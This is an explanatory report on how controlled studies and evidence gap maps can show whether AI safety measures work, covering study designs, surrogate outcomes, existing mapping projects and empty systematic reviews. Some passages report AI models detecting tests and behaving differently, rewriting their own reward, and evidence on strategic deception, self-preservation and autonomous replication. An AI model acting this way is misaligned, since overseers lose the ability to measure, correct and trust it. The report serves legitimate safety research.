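# Controlled evidence for AI safety measures, and how evidence gap maps can guide research funding

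## What counts as controlled evidence that a safety measure works?

AI safety measures are actions meant to reduce the harm an AI system causes or helps others to cause. Some are technical, such as removing dangerous material from the training data, training a model to refuse certain requests, or putting a filter between the model and its users. Others are organisational, such as releasing a model to a few users first, or publishing what a red team (a group that deliberately tries to make the model fail) has found. Researchers also call these measures mitigations, safeguards or interventions. Controlled evidence for a measure comes from a study that compares outcomes with and without it under otherwise similar conditions. Researchers have found such evidence for only some measures, and they keep track of which ones in evidence gap maps, which are tables of measures against outcomes.

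A comparison matters because low harm can have causes other than the safety measure. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis guided by more than 100 experts, describes how several developers in 2025 could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons. They released the models anyway, with stronger filters on requests and answers. If no novice builds such a weapon in the years that follow, the filters may be the reason. But the novices might have failed without the filters, since some experts think the hard part is obtaining equipment and regulated materials and carrying out the procedures. Or perhaps nobody tried. The developer would see no attacks in all three cases, so it could not tell from that alone whether the filters worked.

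### What each kind of comparison rules out

A hypothetical example helps distinguish the designs. Fraudsters use a company's chat assistant to write emails that trick people into sending money, so the company adds a filter that blocks requests for such emails. It then counts the victim complaints it can trace to its users, per 100,000 accounts.

A before-and-after comparison contrasts the month before the filter with the month after it. Because the company compares its users with themselves, lasting differences between groups of users cannot explain the result. But something else that changed in the meantime could explain it, such as a police raid, the end of a holiday season, or a rival assistant that writes better scams. Companies also tend to add filters after a bad month, and the month after an unusually bad one is likely to be better even without a filter.

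This weakness affects developers' own figures on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model processes. Bengio and colleagues plot the share of attacks that succeeded within ten attempts against major models released between May 2024 and August 2025. The share fell over time but stayed fairly high. Newer models differ from older ones in more than their safeguards, including training data and size, so the fall can't be attributed to a particular safeguard.

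A quasi-experiment adds an untreated group, without random assignment, and a design meant to remove other differences between the groups. Suppose the company switches the filter on in one country in March and leaves a second country without it until the summer. Complaints fall from 50 to 30 in the first country and from 40 to 32 in the second. The second country's fall of 8 is an estimate of what would have happened in the first without the filter, so the filter's estimated effect is the remaining 12 of the first country's fall of 20. Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences. It removes lasting differences between the countries and any shock that affected both equally. It assumes that complaints in the two countries would have moved in parallel without the filter, which nobody can fully check. The assumption would fail if, for example, a police raid reduced complaints in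 the first country alone.

In a randomised trial the company draws lots to decide which accounts get the filter. The gain is easiest to see in symbols. Let $Y_1$ be the complaints an account would cause with the filter and $Y_0$ the complaints the same account would cause without it, let $T=1$ mark the accounts that have the filter and $T=0$ those that do not, and let $E$ stand for an average. Then

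$$E[Y_1\mid T=1]-E[Y_0\mid T=0]=E[Y_1-Y_0\mid T=1]+\big(E[Y_0\mid T=1]-E[Y_0\mid T=0]\big)$$

The left side is the difference the company observes. The first term on the right is the filter's effect on the accounts that have it. The bracket is the difference the two groups would have shown without the filter. A lottery makes the bracket zero on average, for both known and unknown causes, and statistical theory gives the size of the difference that chance could still produce. In a quasi-experiment, the researchers have to argue that the bracket is zero.

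Both designs are controlled comparisons. A plain before-and-after study qualifies only if nothing else important changed, which is rare outside a laboratory. Even a randomised trial can mislead, because a fraudster whose account has the filter can borrow one that lacks it. The trial then no longer compares what happens with the filter to what happens without it.

### When the control is a copy of the model

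A developer can send a request to a model with a filter, then send the identical request to the same model without one, and so observe both the outcome with the filter ($Y_1$) and the outcome without it ($Y_0$) for a single case. This kind of control is impossible in medicine, because no patient can both take a drug and not take it.

Testing a measure that acts during training requires two copies of the model, one trained with the measure and one without, and alike in everything else. If the measure deletes virology papers from the training data, for example, the treated copy trains on less text, so a fair comparison replaces the deleted papers with harmless ones. Two training runs can also differ by chance, because the starting weights (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and the order of the data are random. A single run of each version therefore leaves some doubt about small effects.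 Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, and a full-size control copy would repeat much of that expense for a model that isn't meant to be sold. This is a strong reason to run such comparisons on smaller models, or on measures that come late in training.

The choice of test requests can also distort the result. In adversarial training, for example, researchers attack a model and then train it to withstand those attacks. If they test the trained and untrained copies only on the same kinds of attack, they will probably find a large gap between the two. But Bengio and colleagues note that attackers keep finding new attacks that work on the most advanced models. A fairer test lets attackers study the trained copy and adapt their attacks to it.

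### Outputs, behaviour and harm

Even a flawless comparison shows a safety measure's effect only on the outcome that was measured. Weidinger and colleagues, in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), divide the evaluation of AI systems into three layers: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. In their example, misinformation, tests of a model can indicate whether it is likely to produce false statements, but assessing the risk also requires evidence about the people who use the model and the society around them. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement among the people who label data for language models, restates the framework and says that tests of the system in isolation give early indications of harm but not sufficient evidence of it.

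The same division applies to safety measures. A study can test whether a measure changes the model's outputs, whether it changes what people do with the model, or whether it reduces harm in the world. The hypothetical email filter shows how an effect can shrink between the model's outputs and harm in the world.

At the first level, the company sends 1,000 requests for fraudulent emails to two copies of the assistant. The copy without the filter answers 800 of them and the copy with the filter answers 40, a reduction of 95%.

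At the second level, researchers recruit 200 people and randomly assign half to the filtered copy of the model and half to the unfiltered copy. Each person has an hour to produce a convincing scam email and may also use any other tools they would use at home. With the unfiltered copy, 90 of the 100 people succeed. With the filtered copy, 81 of the 100 do, because most of the people the filter stops either rephrase the request as a marketing exercise or switch to another company's model. The filter now reduces the number of people who succeed by only 10%.

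At the third level, the outcome is the money victims lose. Suppose fraudsters are limited by the supply of stolen addresses and of bank accounts to receive the payments, not by the supply of text. The few who fail to produce an email buy one from somebody who succeeded, so the same number of messages goes out and losses do not change. All three findings are correct, so a press release could accurately quote only the 95% and omit that losses stayed the same.

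The share of harmful requests that a model answers is a surrogate outcome, a measurable stand-in for the harm of interest. Surrogates are quick and inexpensive to measure, and for catastrophic harms they may be the only outcomes researchers can ethically measure. Their reliability depends on the links between model behavior and actual harm, which need evidence of their own. Surrogates can also miss a measure's benefits. For example, a bank that delays suspicious transfers could reduce losses from AI-written scams without changing any model's outputs, so a test of those outputs would show no effect.

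Studies of safety measures also need external validity, the degree to which a finding holds outside the conditions of the study. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between results in tests before release and in real use. In one of their examples, tools that detect deepfakes (AI-generated recordings of events that never took place) performed about 50% worse on real-world deepfakes than on the usual test collections. In another, researchers trained language models to sound warm, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard benchmarks stayed close to those of more reliable models, so a developer who relied on the benchmarks would have missed the change. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, which can distort even a well-controlled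 comparison. If the copies with and without the safety measure both behave well because they detect a test, the measure will appear to have no effect. If only the copy with the measure does so, the measure will appear more effective than it is.

### Hazard studies are a different kind of evidence

Many well-designed experiments in AI safety, called hazard studies in this report, test how much harm an AI system can do or help with, rather than testing a safety measure. They are easy to mistake for tests of a measure because they may also be randomised trials with control groups. But a hazard study compares people who have an AI system with people who do not, whereas a study of a safety measure compares an AI system that has the measure with one that lacks it.

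Adding a third group to the email experiment would show both contrasts. If another 100 people attempted the task with no assistant and 60 of them finished, the unfiltered assistant would have raised the success rate from 60% to 90%, a hazard of 30 percentage points. The filter lowers the rate to 81%, so it removes 9 of those 30 points. Researchers who ran only the no-assistant and unfiltered groups would find a large hazard but would not learn whether the filter reduces it.

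Research on biological weapons includes a few two-group studies of this kind, which are expensive and hard to run, and benchmark tests that compare a model's score with human experts' scores. Bengio and colleagues define an uplift study as one that compares how well people perform a task with an AI model and with a baseline such as internet access alone. The real task would be illegal and unethical, so participants often work on harmless substitutes such as culturing low-risk bacteria. Earlier uplift studies had few and possibly unrepresentative participants, and found small effects or none, generally not statistically significant. A more recent one found that AI systems gave substantial help compared with the internet alone. Those systems had no relevant safeguards, which is appropriate for measuring the hazard but doesn't show what safeguards would have achieved. The novice biology trial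 that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium, helped fund is also an uplift study. Safeguards proposed for this field include removing pathogen data from training and restricting access to risky tools, but Bengio and colleagues write that many "have not been thoroughly tested".

Research on persuasion shows the same imbalance. Bengio and colleagues tabulate seven experiments, from a large literature, on how much AI systems change what people believe or do. The experiments had more than 116,000 participants in total. In one, which used trivia questions, beliefs moved by 17 percentage points after people talked with an AI system and by 9 after they talked with another person. All seven measured how strong the influence was. Bengio and colleagues find mixed evidence for every measure proposed against manipulation.

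A study of warning labels on AI-generated videos, which they also cite, does test a measure. The labels raised participants' accuracy at identifying such videos from 10.7% to 21.6%, so almost four in five still went undetected. This is a second-level effect because it concerns what people notice. Whether fewer people fall for fraud as a result is a third-level question. Counting this study with the seven persuasion experiments would give a total of eight experiments on AI influence, which could easily leave the impression that countermeasures had received most of the attention.

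### What is missing on mitigations in practice

Bengio and colleagues reviewed research published before December 2025 and found that evidence on the real-world effectiveness of risk management practices was limited. They explain that without incident reporting and monitoring, it is hard to assess how far the practices reduce risk or how consistently companies carry them out. Systematic data on how common and how severe the harms are remain scarce for most risks, so a study at the third level often lacks the data to measure its outcome. Three months earlier, an update in the same series, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), had traced the uncertainty about safeguards to a similar cause, a shortage of shared metrics for how they perform in the real world over time.

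Doubt about whether companies carry out their safety measures also makes those measures hard to evaluate. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, which set out what a developer will do if its models reach certain dangerous capabilities. Bengio and colleagues regard the effect of these frameworks as uncertain. Outsiders have made few assessments of compliance, because most frameworks are recent, little information is public and no standardised external audit exists. A study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had kept them unevenly. Comparing companies with and without a framework therefore would not show what the promised actions achieve unless researchers first established which companies had taken them.

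Evidence on technical safeguards is limited across the different ways people use AI systems, and developers vary widely in how much they disclose. A key unknown is whether techniques meant to prevent misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, work against real attackers. Evidence is scarcest for societal resilience measures, such as media literacy programmes and incident response plans, which help a society absorb harm. Little concrete research tests these measures in an AI context, and the examples that Bengio and colleagues list are precedents that did not involve AI.

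They sound more confident about individual techniques. In a table of 17 technical safeguards, they describe content filters as "very effective" against accidental harm and misuse, and sandboxing, which prevents an AI agent from acting directly on the outside world, as effective too. The entries do not include effect sizes, what the safeguard was compared with, or which of the three levels the outcome was measured at. The table and the cautious passages need not conflict, because a filter can block most harmful requests in a test while its effect on harm in the world remains unknown. But readers cannot check this from the table, and words like "limited" and "sparse" can mean a handful of controlled studies or none.

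## How is an evidence gap map made, and what maps exist for AI safety?

An evidence gap map is a table in which each cell lists the studies that tested one measure's effect on one outcome. It gives counts of studies instead of words such as "limited" and "sparse". The mapmakers also publish their search methods so that others can repeat the search.

*Evidence and gap maps* (Saran and White, 2018) traces the format to 2003, when two research centres published early versions on complementary medicine and on student learning. In 2010, the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which collects studies of development programmes, produced its first map, on how farming programmes affect health and nutrition. *Evidence Gap Maps* (Snilstveit, Vojtkova and colleagues, 2013), a World Bank working paper, described 3ie's method. *Guidance for producing a Campbell evidence and gap map* (White,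 Albers and colleagues, 2020) turned that method into detailed instructions for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social programmes.

### Rows, columns and inclusion criteria

Mapmakers begin by choosing the row headings, which are measures, and the column headings, which are outcomes. White and colleagues consider this the most important stage and often the hardest. Snilstveit and colleagues arrange the outcomes along the causal chain, from intermediate outcomes to final ones and then cost-effectiveness. In AI safety, the chain would run from a model's outputs, through what people do with the model, to harm in the world.

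The headings have to cover the whole field without overlapping, so that a study of a single measure has one obvious place. White and colleagues recommend four to six main headings for the rows and for the columns, with four to six subheadings under each, and advise "a few big holes rather than many small holes". They mainly worry that users will get lost in a very detailed table and that coders will struggle to place studies in it. Detail also changes how neglected a field looks. If 40 studies each belong in one cell, a table of 5 rows and 5 columns could be full, but a table of 25 rows and 25 columns would have at least 585 empty cells out of 625. The number of empty cells therefore means little unless readers also know how finely the mapmakers divided the table.

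If the field has a widely accepted classification, mapmakers should start from it. Otherwise they read the main organisations' strategy documents, then project documents and earlier reviews, and consult funders, practitioners and researchers. In one exercise that White and colleagues describe, participants write one measure on each card, sort the cards into piles of similar measures and name each pile. People tend to want a row for their own programme, and the mapmakers have to resist this or the table becomes unmanageable. The mapmakers then write a dictionary that defines every label, ideally with an example study for each.

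The next step is to set inclusion criteria using the PICOS checklist: population, intervention, comparison, outcome and study design. For the hypothetical filter against scam emails, the population would be users of a chat assistant, the intervention would be the filter, and the comparison would be the same assistant without it. The outcome could be anything from the number of scam emails produced to the amount of money lost.

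Study design is probably the hardest item to settle for AI safety. In a map of homelessness programmes, which White and colleagues use as an example, coders distinguish systematic reviews, randomised trials, other studies with a comparison group, and before-and-after studies. An AI safety map would need another category for tests on two copies of a model. The mapmakers would also have to decide whether to accept developers' before-and-after figures, which would fill more cells, some with weak evidence. They should decide before they know which cells the choice affects. This is one reason to write the choice into a protocol, a plan that also contains the headings, search strategy and coding form.

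### Searching, screening and coding

The team making a Campbell map searches several databases and documents the search terms. It also checks the references of about 20 recent studies, looks for newer papers that cite any of 10 to 20 well-known ones, and adds every eligible study from the systematic reviews it finds. It checks registries for ongoing studies, because a gap already being filled is less urgent. Two people screen the results against the criteria, and a flow diagram accounts for the records excluded at each stage. A systematic review typically involves screening 2,000 to 5,000 records, but a map may involve 15,000 to 30,000. Screening that many can take four to six weeks of full-time work, even with software that helps sort them.

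Snilstveit and colleagues thought a less extensive search was acceptable for a map meant mainly to guide research funding, but wanted a comprehensive search for one meant to inform policy. They had some evidence that shorter searches can work. A group that mapped research on brain and spinal cord injuries had found that a simpler search returned far fewer records than a very broad one and missed no important reference.

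Even so, a short search is risky if the map is meant to identify gaps. If the search misses the only study in a cell, the map shows a false gap and a funder might pay for work that already exists, whereas missing one of ten studies makes little difference. The risk is higher in AI safety because much of the research appears in preprints, company reports and blog posts, which the usual academic databases may not cover. The comprehensive search that White and colleagues ask for is therefore better here, although it takes more work.

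Coders then record which measure each study tested, on which outcomes and with what design. They first try out the coding form on 20 to 30 studies and revise the headings if necessary. A study with several outcomes appears in several cells, so adding up the cells overstates the amount of evidence. One study can also produce several papers. In the homelessness map, one Canadian study of a housing programme in five cities accounts for around 20 entries.

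White and colleagues recommend, but do not require, that the team also appraise the quality of the studies. 3ie grades systematic reviews as high, medium or low confidence and colours them green, orange or red. It leaves primary studies ungraded because grading them would take too long, according to Saran and White. Grading can show that few of the reviews in a map merit high confidence. 3ie's 2011 map of HIV/AIDS programmes in low- and middle-income countries contained 43 completed systematic reviews and 11 protocols for planned ones, spread over 16 kinds of programme and 13 kinds of outcome, but only eight of the reviews were rated high confidence.

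The finished map is usually an interactive table. A larger bubble in a cell means more studies, its colour can indicate their quality, and filters let users display only randomised trials, for example. A map usually takes 6 to 12 months to make, and White and colleagues recommend updating it every year. Developers replace AI models more often than that. A test of a safety filter on last year's model would still belong in the map, but users would need to know which model was tested, so they should be able to filter studies by model and date.

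### Why a full cell does not mean that a measure works

A filled cell in an evidence gap map shows that somebody has measured the effect, whatever the result. Suppose the three findings about the email filter (a large effect on outputs, a small one on behaviour and none on losses) came from separate studies. Each of the three cells would contain one study, so the cell for losses would look as full as the cell for outputs, even though its study found no benefit.

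Saran and White warn that people who commission maps often misunderstand this. White and colleagues generally advise against coding the direction or size of effects, even though marking each study as a success or a failure would be the obvious remedy. Some mapmakers do something similar. The Evidence-Based Policing Matrix, a map of crime prevention research, has symbols for the direction and statistical significance of each result, and Snilstveit and colleagues thought gap maps could adopt the idea.

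A small calculation supports their advice. Say a filter really does reduce fraud, and five small trials each have a 30% chance of detecting the reduction. The chance that at least three of the five detect it is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}(0.3)^k(0.7)^{5-k}\approx 0.16$$

So there is an 84% chance that most of the symbols would count against a filter that works. Someone who combined the data from all five trials would be much more likely to find the effect.

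A systematic review gathers all the eligible studies on a narrow question, such as whether filters reduce fraud, and combines their results to try to answer it. A map covers a whole field and records much less about each study. A scoping review is as broad as a map, but Snilstveit and colleagues note that its search may be limited and that it does not appraise quality or arrange the studies in a table of measures and outcomes. They admit that researchers use these labels inconsistently, so it is safer to check how a "map" was made than to rely on its title.

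The meaning of a blank cell also depends on whether the map contains primary studies or only reviews. In a map of reviews, a blank cell means that nobody has reviewed the subject, though dozens of trials could still exist. White and colleagues call this a gap in evidence synthesis and ask mapmakers not to present it as a gap in evidence.

### What researchers have mapped for AI safety

Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, come closest to supplying the rows. Led by researchers at MIT, they took 13 widely discussed documents from 2023 to 2025, including government guidance, draft rules and academic reports, and extracted 831 actions meant to reduce AI risks. They sorted 815 of these into four categories with 23 subcategories:

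| Category | Actions | Largest subcategory |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and oversight | 248 | Risk management (125) |
| Technical and security | 101 | Model safety engineering (38) |
| Operational process | 295 | Testing and auditing (127) |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | Risk disclosure (44) |

Staged deployment, in which a developer expands access only after safety checks, accounts for eight actions in five documents. Model alignment accounts for nine actions, also in five documents. Saeri and colleagues point out that these counts do not show how much attention each measure deserves or receives in practice. The counts also depend on how finely each document divides its recommendations. One document from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology contributed 203 actions and one from the UK government contributed 170, together 45% of the total.

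The taxonomy has 23 subcategories, which is about the right number of rows for a Campbell map. But some categories overlap, such as risk management with post-deployment monitoring and risk disclosure, so two coders could put the same study in different rows. The team also found that documents use "red teaming" for different activities by different actors, so a map would need to define the term before anyone could count studies of it. The scan is less useful for the columns, because many of the 831 actions are listed without the risk they should reduce. It also provides no studies for the cells. Saeri and colleagues did not search systematically for documents or evaluate whether any of the actions work.

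Two other projects count research papers by topic. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched Web of Science and Scopus, two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research, on 1 November 2023. Their query required a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for a stage in a system's life, such as "train" or "deploy". It returned 2,666 papers, and they found another 117 by following references from 11 influential works. They kept 383 papers after screening.

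They sorted these papers by risk and by the kind of method proposed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning data that could make a model fail. A strength of the search is that other researchers could rerun it. But it was meant to find which remedies researchers had proposed, and the query had no terms for study design. A paper with a new training method therefore counts whether or not it reports testing the method against a control. The search also left out most preprints, all forum posts and much of what AI companies publish.

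*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) extends the same pair's earlier collection. They added preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, and compared the safety papers with papers from two AI ethics conferences. The combined set has 3,555 papers, up to July 2025. One author assigned each paper up to three categories of risks and remedies from its title and abstract alone. This is a reasonable way to identify a paper's topic, but it would work poorly for finding controlled comparisons because abstracts often omit what the researchers compared a method with.

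*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined generative AI papers from five leading companies and six US universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. It used a language model to find and classify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. Company research increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-stakes matters in deployment, such as persuasion, misinformation, or medical and financial uses. These percentages do not separate papers that measure such risks from papers that test remedies.

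Strauss and colleagues' explanation of the imbalance is still relevant to a map of measures. Companies hold the usage logs and incident reports that show how deployed systems behave, and they have commercial reasons not to publish unfavourable findings. Outside researchers have little access to these data. If this explanation is right, independent researchers would find the cells for harm in the world the hardest to fill.

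### A map of hazards: evidence on loss of control

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, go further than the topic counts by assessing the quality of individual studies. They define loss of control as a situation in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. They used earlier writing on how this might happen to list eight properties of AI systems that could contribute to it, and they rated 19 studies of whether AI systems have these properties.

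Three authors independently rated each study's construct, content and external validity as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and settled disagreements by majority vote. Construct validity is whether a test measures the property it claims to measure. For example, a model may recognise a public benchmark because it memorised it, even if it has no knowledge of its own situation. Content validity is whether the test covers all the important parts of the property, and external validity is whether the result would hold outside the test.

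A single "insufficient" score made a study's evidence "speculative". If most scores were cautionary, the property was rated "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on the direction of the finding. If most were reasonable, it was "highly plausible" or "highly implausible". Uuk and colleagues then combined the judgments for each property. The 19 studies produced 25 ratings because some covered more than one property.

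| Property | What it means | Ratings for / against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Planning and acting without supervision | 3 / 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Creating and maintaining copies of itself | 1 / 1 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing an unintended goal that worked well in training | 1 / 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible |
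| Reward hacking | Exploiting errors in the reward used for training | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Using knowledge of itself and its circumstances | 3 / 3 | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | Creating false beliefs to achieve something | 6 / 1 | Weakly plausible |

The verdicts describe the strength and direction of the evidence and are not probabilities. No study scored "reasonable" on external validity, mostly because the experiments took place in artificial settings. Uuk and colleagues doubt that researchers could responsibly achieve much higher external validity for the most dangerous properties. The verdict on situational awareness is the least stable. Stricter scoring would change it to "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could change it to "weakly plausible".

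These verdicts have roughly the opposite weakness to a gap map, because they show the quality and direction of the evidence but not its quantity. Goal misgeneralisation gets the same label from one study as strategic deception gets from seven ratings. Uuk and colleagues selected influential and relevant work from existing surveys and online searches up to August 2025, and they acknowledge that this probably favours striking positive results. They decided against a systematic keyword search because the literature is largely preprints and reports without standard index terms, so the search would return many irrelevant papers and miss many relevant ones. Anyone mapping safety measures would face the same problem.

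All eight properties are hazards. Uuk and colleagues asked what near-future models might be capable of and set aside whether guardrails could prevent it. But hazard studies can also test measures. In one of the studies on reward hacking, the researchers trained models in a series of environments that were increasingly easy to cheat in. In a new environment, a small share of the models' attempts involved rewriting their own reward. Retraining against simpler forms of cheating did not eliminate this, and neither did training for harmlessness. A map of measures would have to include that part of the study, so its makers couldn't reject a paper just because its title names a hazard.

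### Looking for a map of controlled studies

A gap map for AI safety has also been proposed in online discussion, with a mock-up. The rows are 13 policies that could change the pace of AI progress, such as taxes, sanctions and treaties, and the columns are data, algorithms and compute. Each cell rates the evidence as low, medium or high. The ratings are invented, as the proposal makes clear, so the table can't be used to judge the evidence on these policies.

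One commenter replied that gap maps work best when a field's basic ideas are settled enough for people to agree on outcomes, and was unsure what the outcome would be in AI safety. The mock-up somewhat supports this objection, because data, algorithms and compute are inputs to AI progress, not harms that anyone wants to reduce. But a map only requires people to agree on whether a study measured a model's outputs, people's behaviour or harm in the world, which they can do even if they disagree about which harms matter most. The commenter also thought a map could be useful just to check whether anyone had done a particular study.

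To do that, somebody would have to search systematically for controlled studies of AI safety measures. A single query on the preprint server arXiv in October 2026 returned six results, and none appeared to report such a search. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because one could be described in different words on arXiv, or be in another repository such as OSF, Zenodo or SSRN, or in a forum post.

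Some recent systematic reviews use similar methods but address different questions. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026) covers AI risks to people under 18, countermeasures and the gaps in those countermeasures. The review searched three digital libraries and screened 735 records. It accepted any empirical study of an AI system that reported relevant risks or countermeasures, so both interviews about parents' fears and a trial of parental controls could qualify. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reviews failures in how researchers evaluate language models and their safety, with literature up to 14 June 2026. It describes the benchmarks, threat models and other materials as too varied for a meaningful combined estimate of effect.

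*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) defines interventions and outcomes for its review of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for its intended use. The interventions are methods and templates for writing these arguments, and an outcome counts as successful if it contributes to reusable safety-case solutions. A review with this outcome can't show whether better arguments lead to safer systems, though they may well do so.

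### A blank frame

A first map could be much smaller than a Campbell map. The frame below has eight measures and the three levels of outcome, with a column for the comparison a study would need to qualify.

| Measure | Compared with | Model outputs | People's behaviour | Harm in the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | A copy trained on unfiltered data | | | |
| Safety training | A copy without that training | | | |
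| Filters on requests and answers | The same model without filters | | | |
| Limits on what AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) can access or do | The same agent with wider permissions | | | |
| Human review of AI outputs or actions | The same system without review | | | |
| Warnings, labels and user training | Users who receive none | Not applicable | | |
| Staged release | Release to everyone at once | | | |
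| Disclosure of red-team and audit findings | Similar findings kept private | | | |

One cell does not apply because a warning changes what people know about an output, not the output itself. Marking that cell as not applicable in advance prevents anyone from counting it as a gap. The study of warning labels on AI-generated videos would go in the cell to its right.

The search terms would need to include those used in machine learning, where researchers seldom describe their experiments as controlled trials. They may report an "ablation", in which they remove one component of a system to see what difference it makes, or a comparison with a "baseline". A search that used only the vocabulary of medicine and social policy would miss many of these studies and leave cells of the map empty even though evidence exists.

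The other 23 cells are blank because the frame contains no search results yet. A cell with no studies would count as empty only after a documented search.

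## What follows when a systematic search finds no qualifying study?

Sometimes a team searches carefully for studies to put in a cell of the map and finds none. Medical researchers call a systematic review empty when its search found no study that met its inclusion criteria. On 15 August 2010, Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews of health care, had 4,320 reviews in its database, and 376 of them (8.7%) were empty. *Empty review evaluation* (Jones, 2022) continued the count for the next eleven years and found 495 empty reviews among 6,488 new and updated records (7.6%).

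The share of reviews that find no qualifying study varies widely between medical specialties. In 2010 it was 26.9% for the Cochrane group that covers cystic fibrosis and genetic disorders, and zero for the group that covers the back, which had 52 reviews. Medicine has trial registers, fairly settled terms and decades of practice with controlled studies, so AI safety researchers should probably expect empty results at least as often.

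### Why reviews come up empty

Moreal, Magro and colleagues (2026), in *Publication Dynamics Where Evidence Is Missing*, collected 15 empty reviews in nursing. They note that a review can be empty because the field is new, because the question is very specific, or because the reviewers set strict criteria for study design. A reader should respond differently in each case.

In a new field the studies may still be under way, so readers should check the date of the search and look for ongoing trials. But newness doesn't always explain an empty review. Of the 376 empty reviews in 2010, only 37 listed an ongoing study, and 28 had first appeared ten or more years earlier. Nobody knows how long reviews typically stay empty. Jamtvedt, Johansen and colleagues tried to find out in 2007, in *Empty reviews in Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews*, but could not trace the reviews' history because Cochrane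 had poorly reported and linked earlier versions.

If the question was very specific, studies that didn't qualify may still contain useful evidence. One of the nursing reviews covered how working conditions relate to nurses' performance, but included only studies that used a particular questionnaire in full. The reviewers found 15,108 records, read 68 papers and kept none, partly because some studies had used only parts of the questionnaire. Those studies are still worth reading for anyone interested in working conditions rather than the questionnaire.

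Strict design criteria also exclude weaker evidence. Reviewers who asked whether isolating newborns prevents hospital infections read seven papers and rejected them all, in some cases because the studies were not randomised. Jones suggests that the share of empty reviews fell slightly after 2010 because more reviews now accept non-randomised studies. Looser criteria don't always prevent empty reviews. Britain's Health Technology Assessment reviews can accept such studies, yet *Nature and reporting characteristics of UK health technology assessment systematic reviews* found two empty reviews, or 7%, in its sample from 2014. For one of the two, the reviewers found no relevant comparative study of any design.

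A review can also find no eligible studies because of the outcome its reviewers chose. *Outcome choice and definition in systematic reviews leads to few eligible studies* examined reviews of eye conditions, of which 20% included no studies and another 9% included only one. It recommends against excluding a study solely because it lacks data on the outcome the reviewers wanted. A gap map can include such a study in the column for the outcome it did measure.

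Some questions are also hard to study. In Jones's count, the groups with the highest shares of empty reviews dealt mainly with conditions of the sensory system and with children who have long-term illnesses. Jones thinks this may be partly because controlled trials are difficult to run in children. A cell can therefore be empty because of a practical or ethical obstacle, even when researchers want to fill it.

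### The dispute over excluded studies

Reviewers who find no eligible study have usually read several that came close. Lang, Edwards and Fleiszer argued in 2007 that these reviewers should report what they observed in the ineligible studies. They worried that reviewers would otherwise make unsupported recommendations or report only that no study qualified. They also called for reporting guidelines for empty reviews.

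Green, Higgins and colleagues (2007), in *Response to paper by Lang A, Edwards N, and Fleiszer A*, agreed that a set structure for reporting could help, but objected to basing conclusions on studies that fail the protocol's criteria, because this increases the risk of bias and may mislead readers. The objection is strong because reviewers write their criteria before they know which studies will be excluded. After a search finds no qualifying study, they know what the excluded studies found and can easily mention the ones that match their expectations. For example, reviewers of scam filters might reject a company's before-and-after figures because a police raid could explain the improvement. If they then call the filter "promising" because of those figures, the criterion hasn't protected readers from being misled.

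Yaffe (2011) pointed out in *How Empty Are Empty Reviews* that excluding studies can also cause bias. If reviewers accept only randomised trials, measures that are easy to randomise will look better supported than measures that apply to a whole country or company, whatever their merits. Yaffe cited evidence that some empty reviews make recommendations without considering this bias.

Cochrane's groups disagreed about whether authors should be able to present evidence from excluded studies. In a survey of the groups' managing editors, 58% of respondents would allow it and 30% would not. Cochrane EPOC's *Reporting empty reviews and results from excluded studies* (2017), written for reviews of how health services work, offers a compromise. Authors who expect to find little reliable evidence can add a secondary objective to the protocol, such as describing what people have tried. They then set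 criteria for those studies, assess their risk of bias and report them under a separate heading. Authors who happened to come across interesting studies should discuss them cautiously and acknowledge that they did not search for them systematically.

Listing the excluded studies, with reasons, settles most of the dispute. The list shows readers what exists, which is what Lang and colleagues mainly wanted. It doesn't need to contain conclusions, which Green and colleagues objected to.

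Some Cochrane staff would rather not publish empty reviews. In a survey Jones describes, their reasons were the time and money involved, the risk of misrepresenting the evidence, and damage to their group's impact factor, a measure of how often other researchers cite its work. Jones adds that empty reviews may have less influence on clinical guidelines and may be an inefficient way to close gaps. The most common reason staff gave for publishing an empty review was that the question was important.

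A shorter format might satisfy both camps. *A new approach to 'empty' reviews* proposes that Cochrane's Airways Group follow the full method until reviewers confirm that a review is empty, then reduce the remaining work and publicise the gap quickly. The group also planned to count the important topics it had turned down because it expected to find no trials. Because of these refusals, the share of published reviews that are empty understates how often evidence is missing. Nobody is obliged to write these reviews for AI safety, so a two-page report of a thorough search is a more realistic goal than a full article.

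### Does silence count against a measure?

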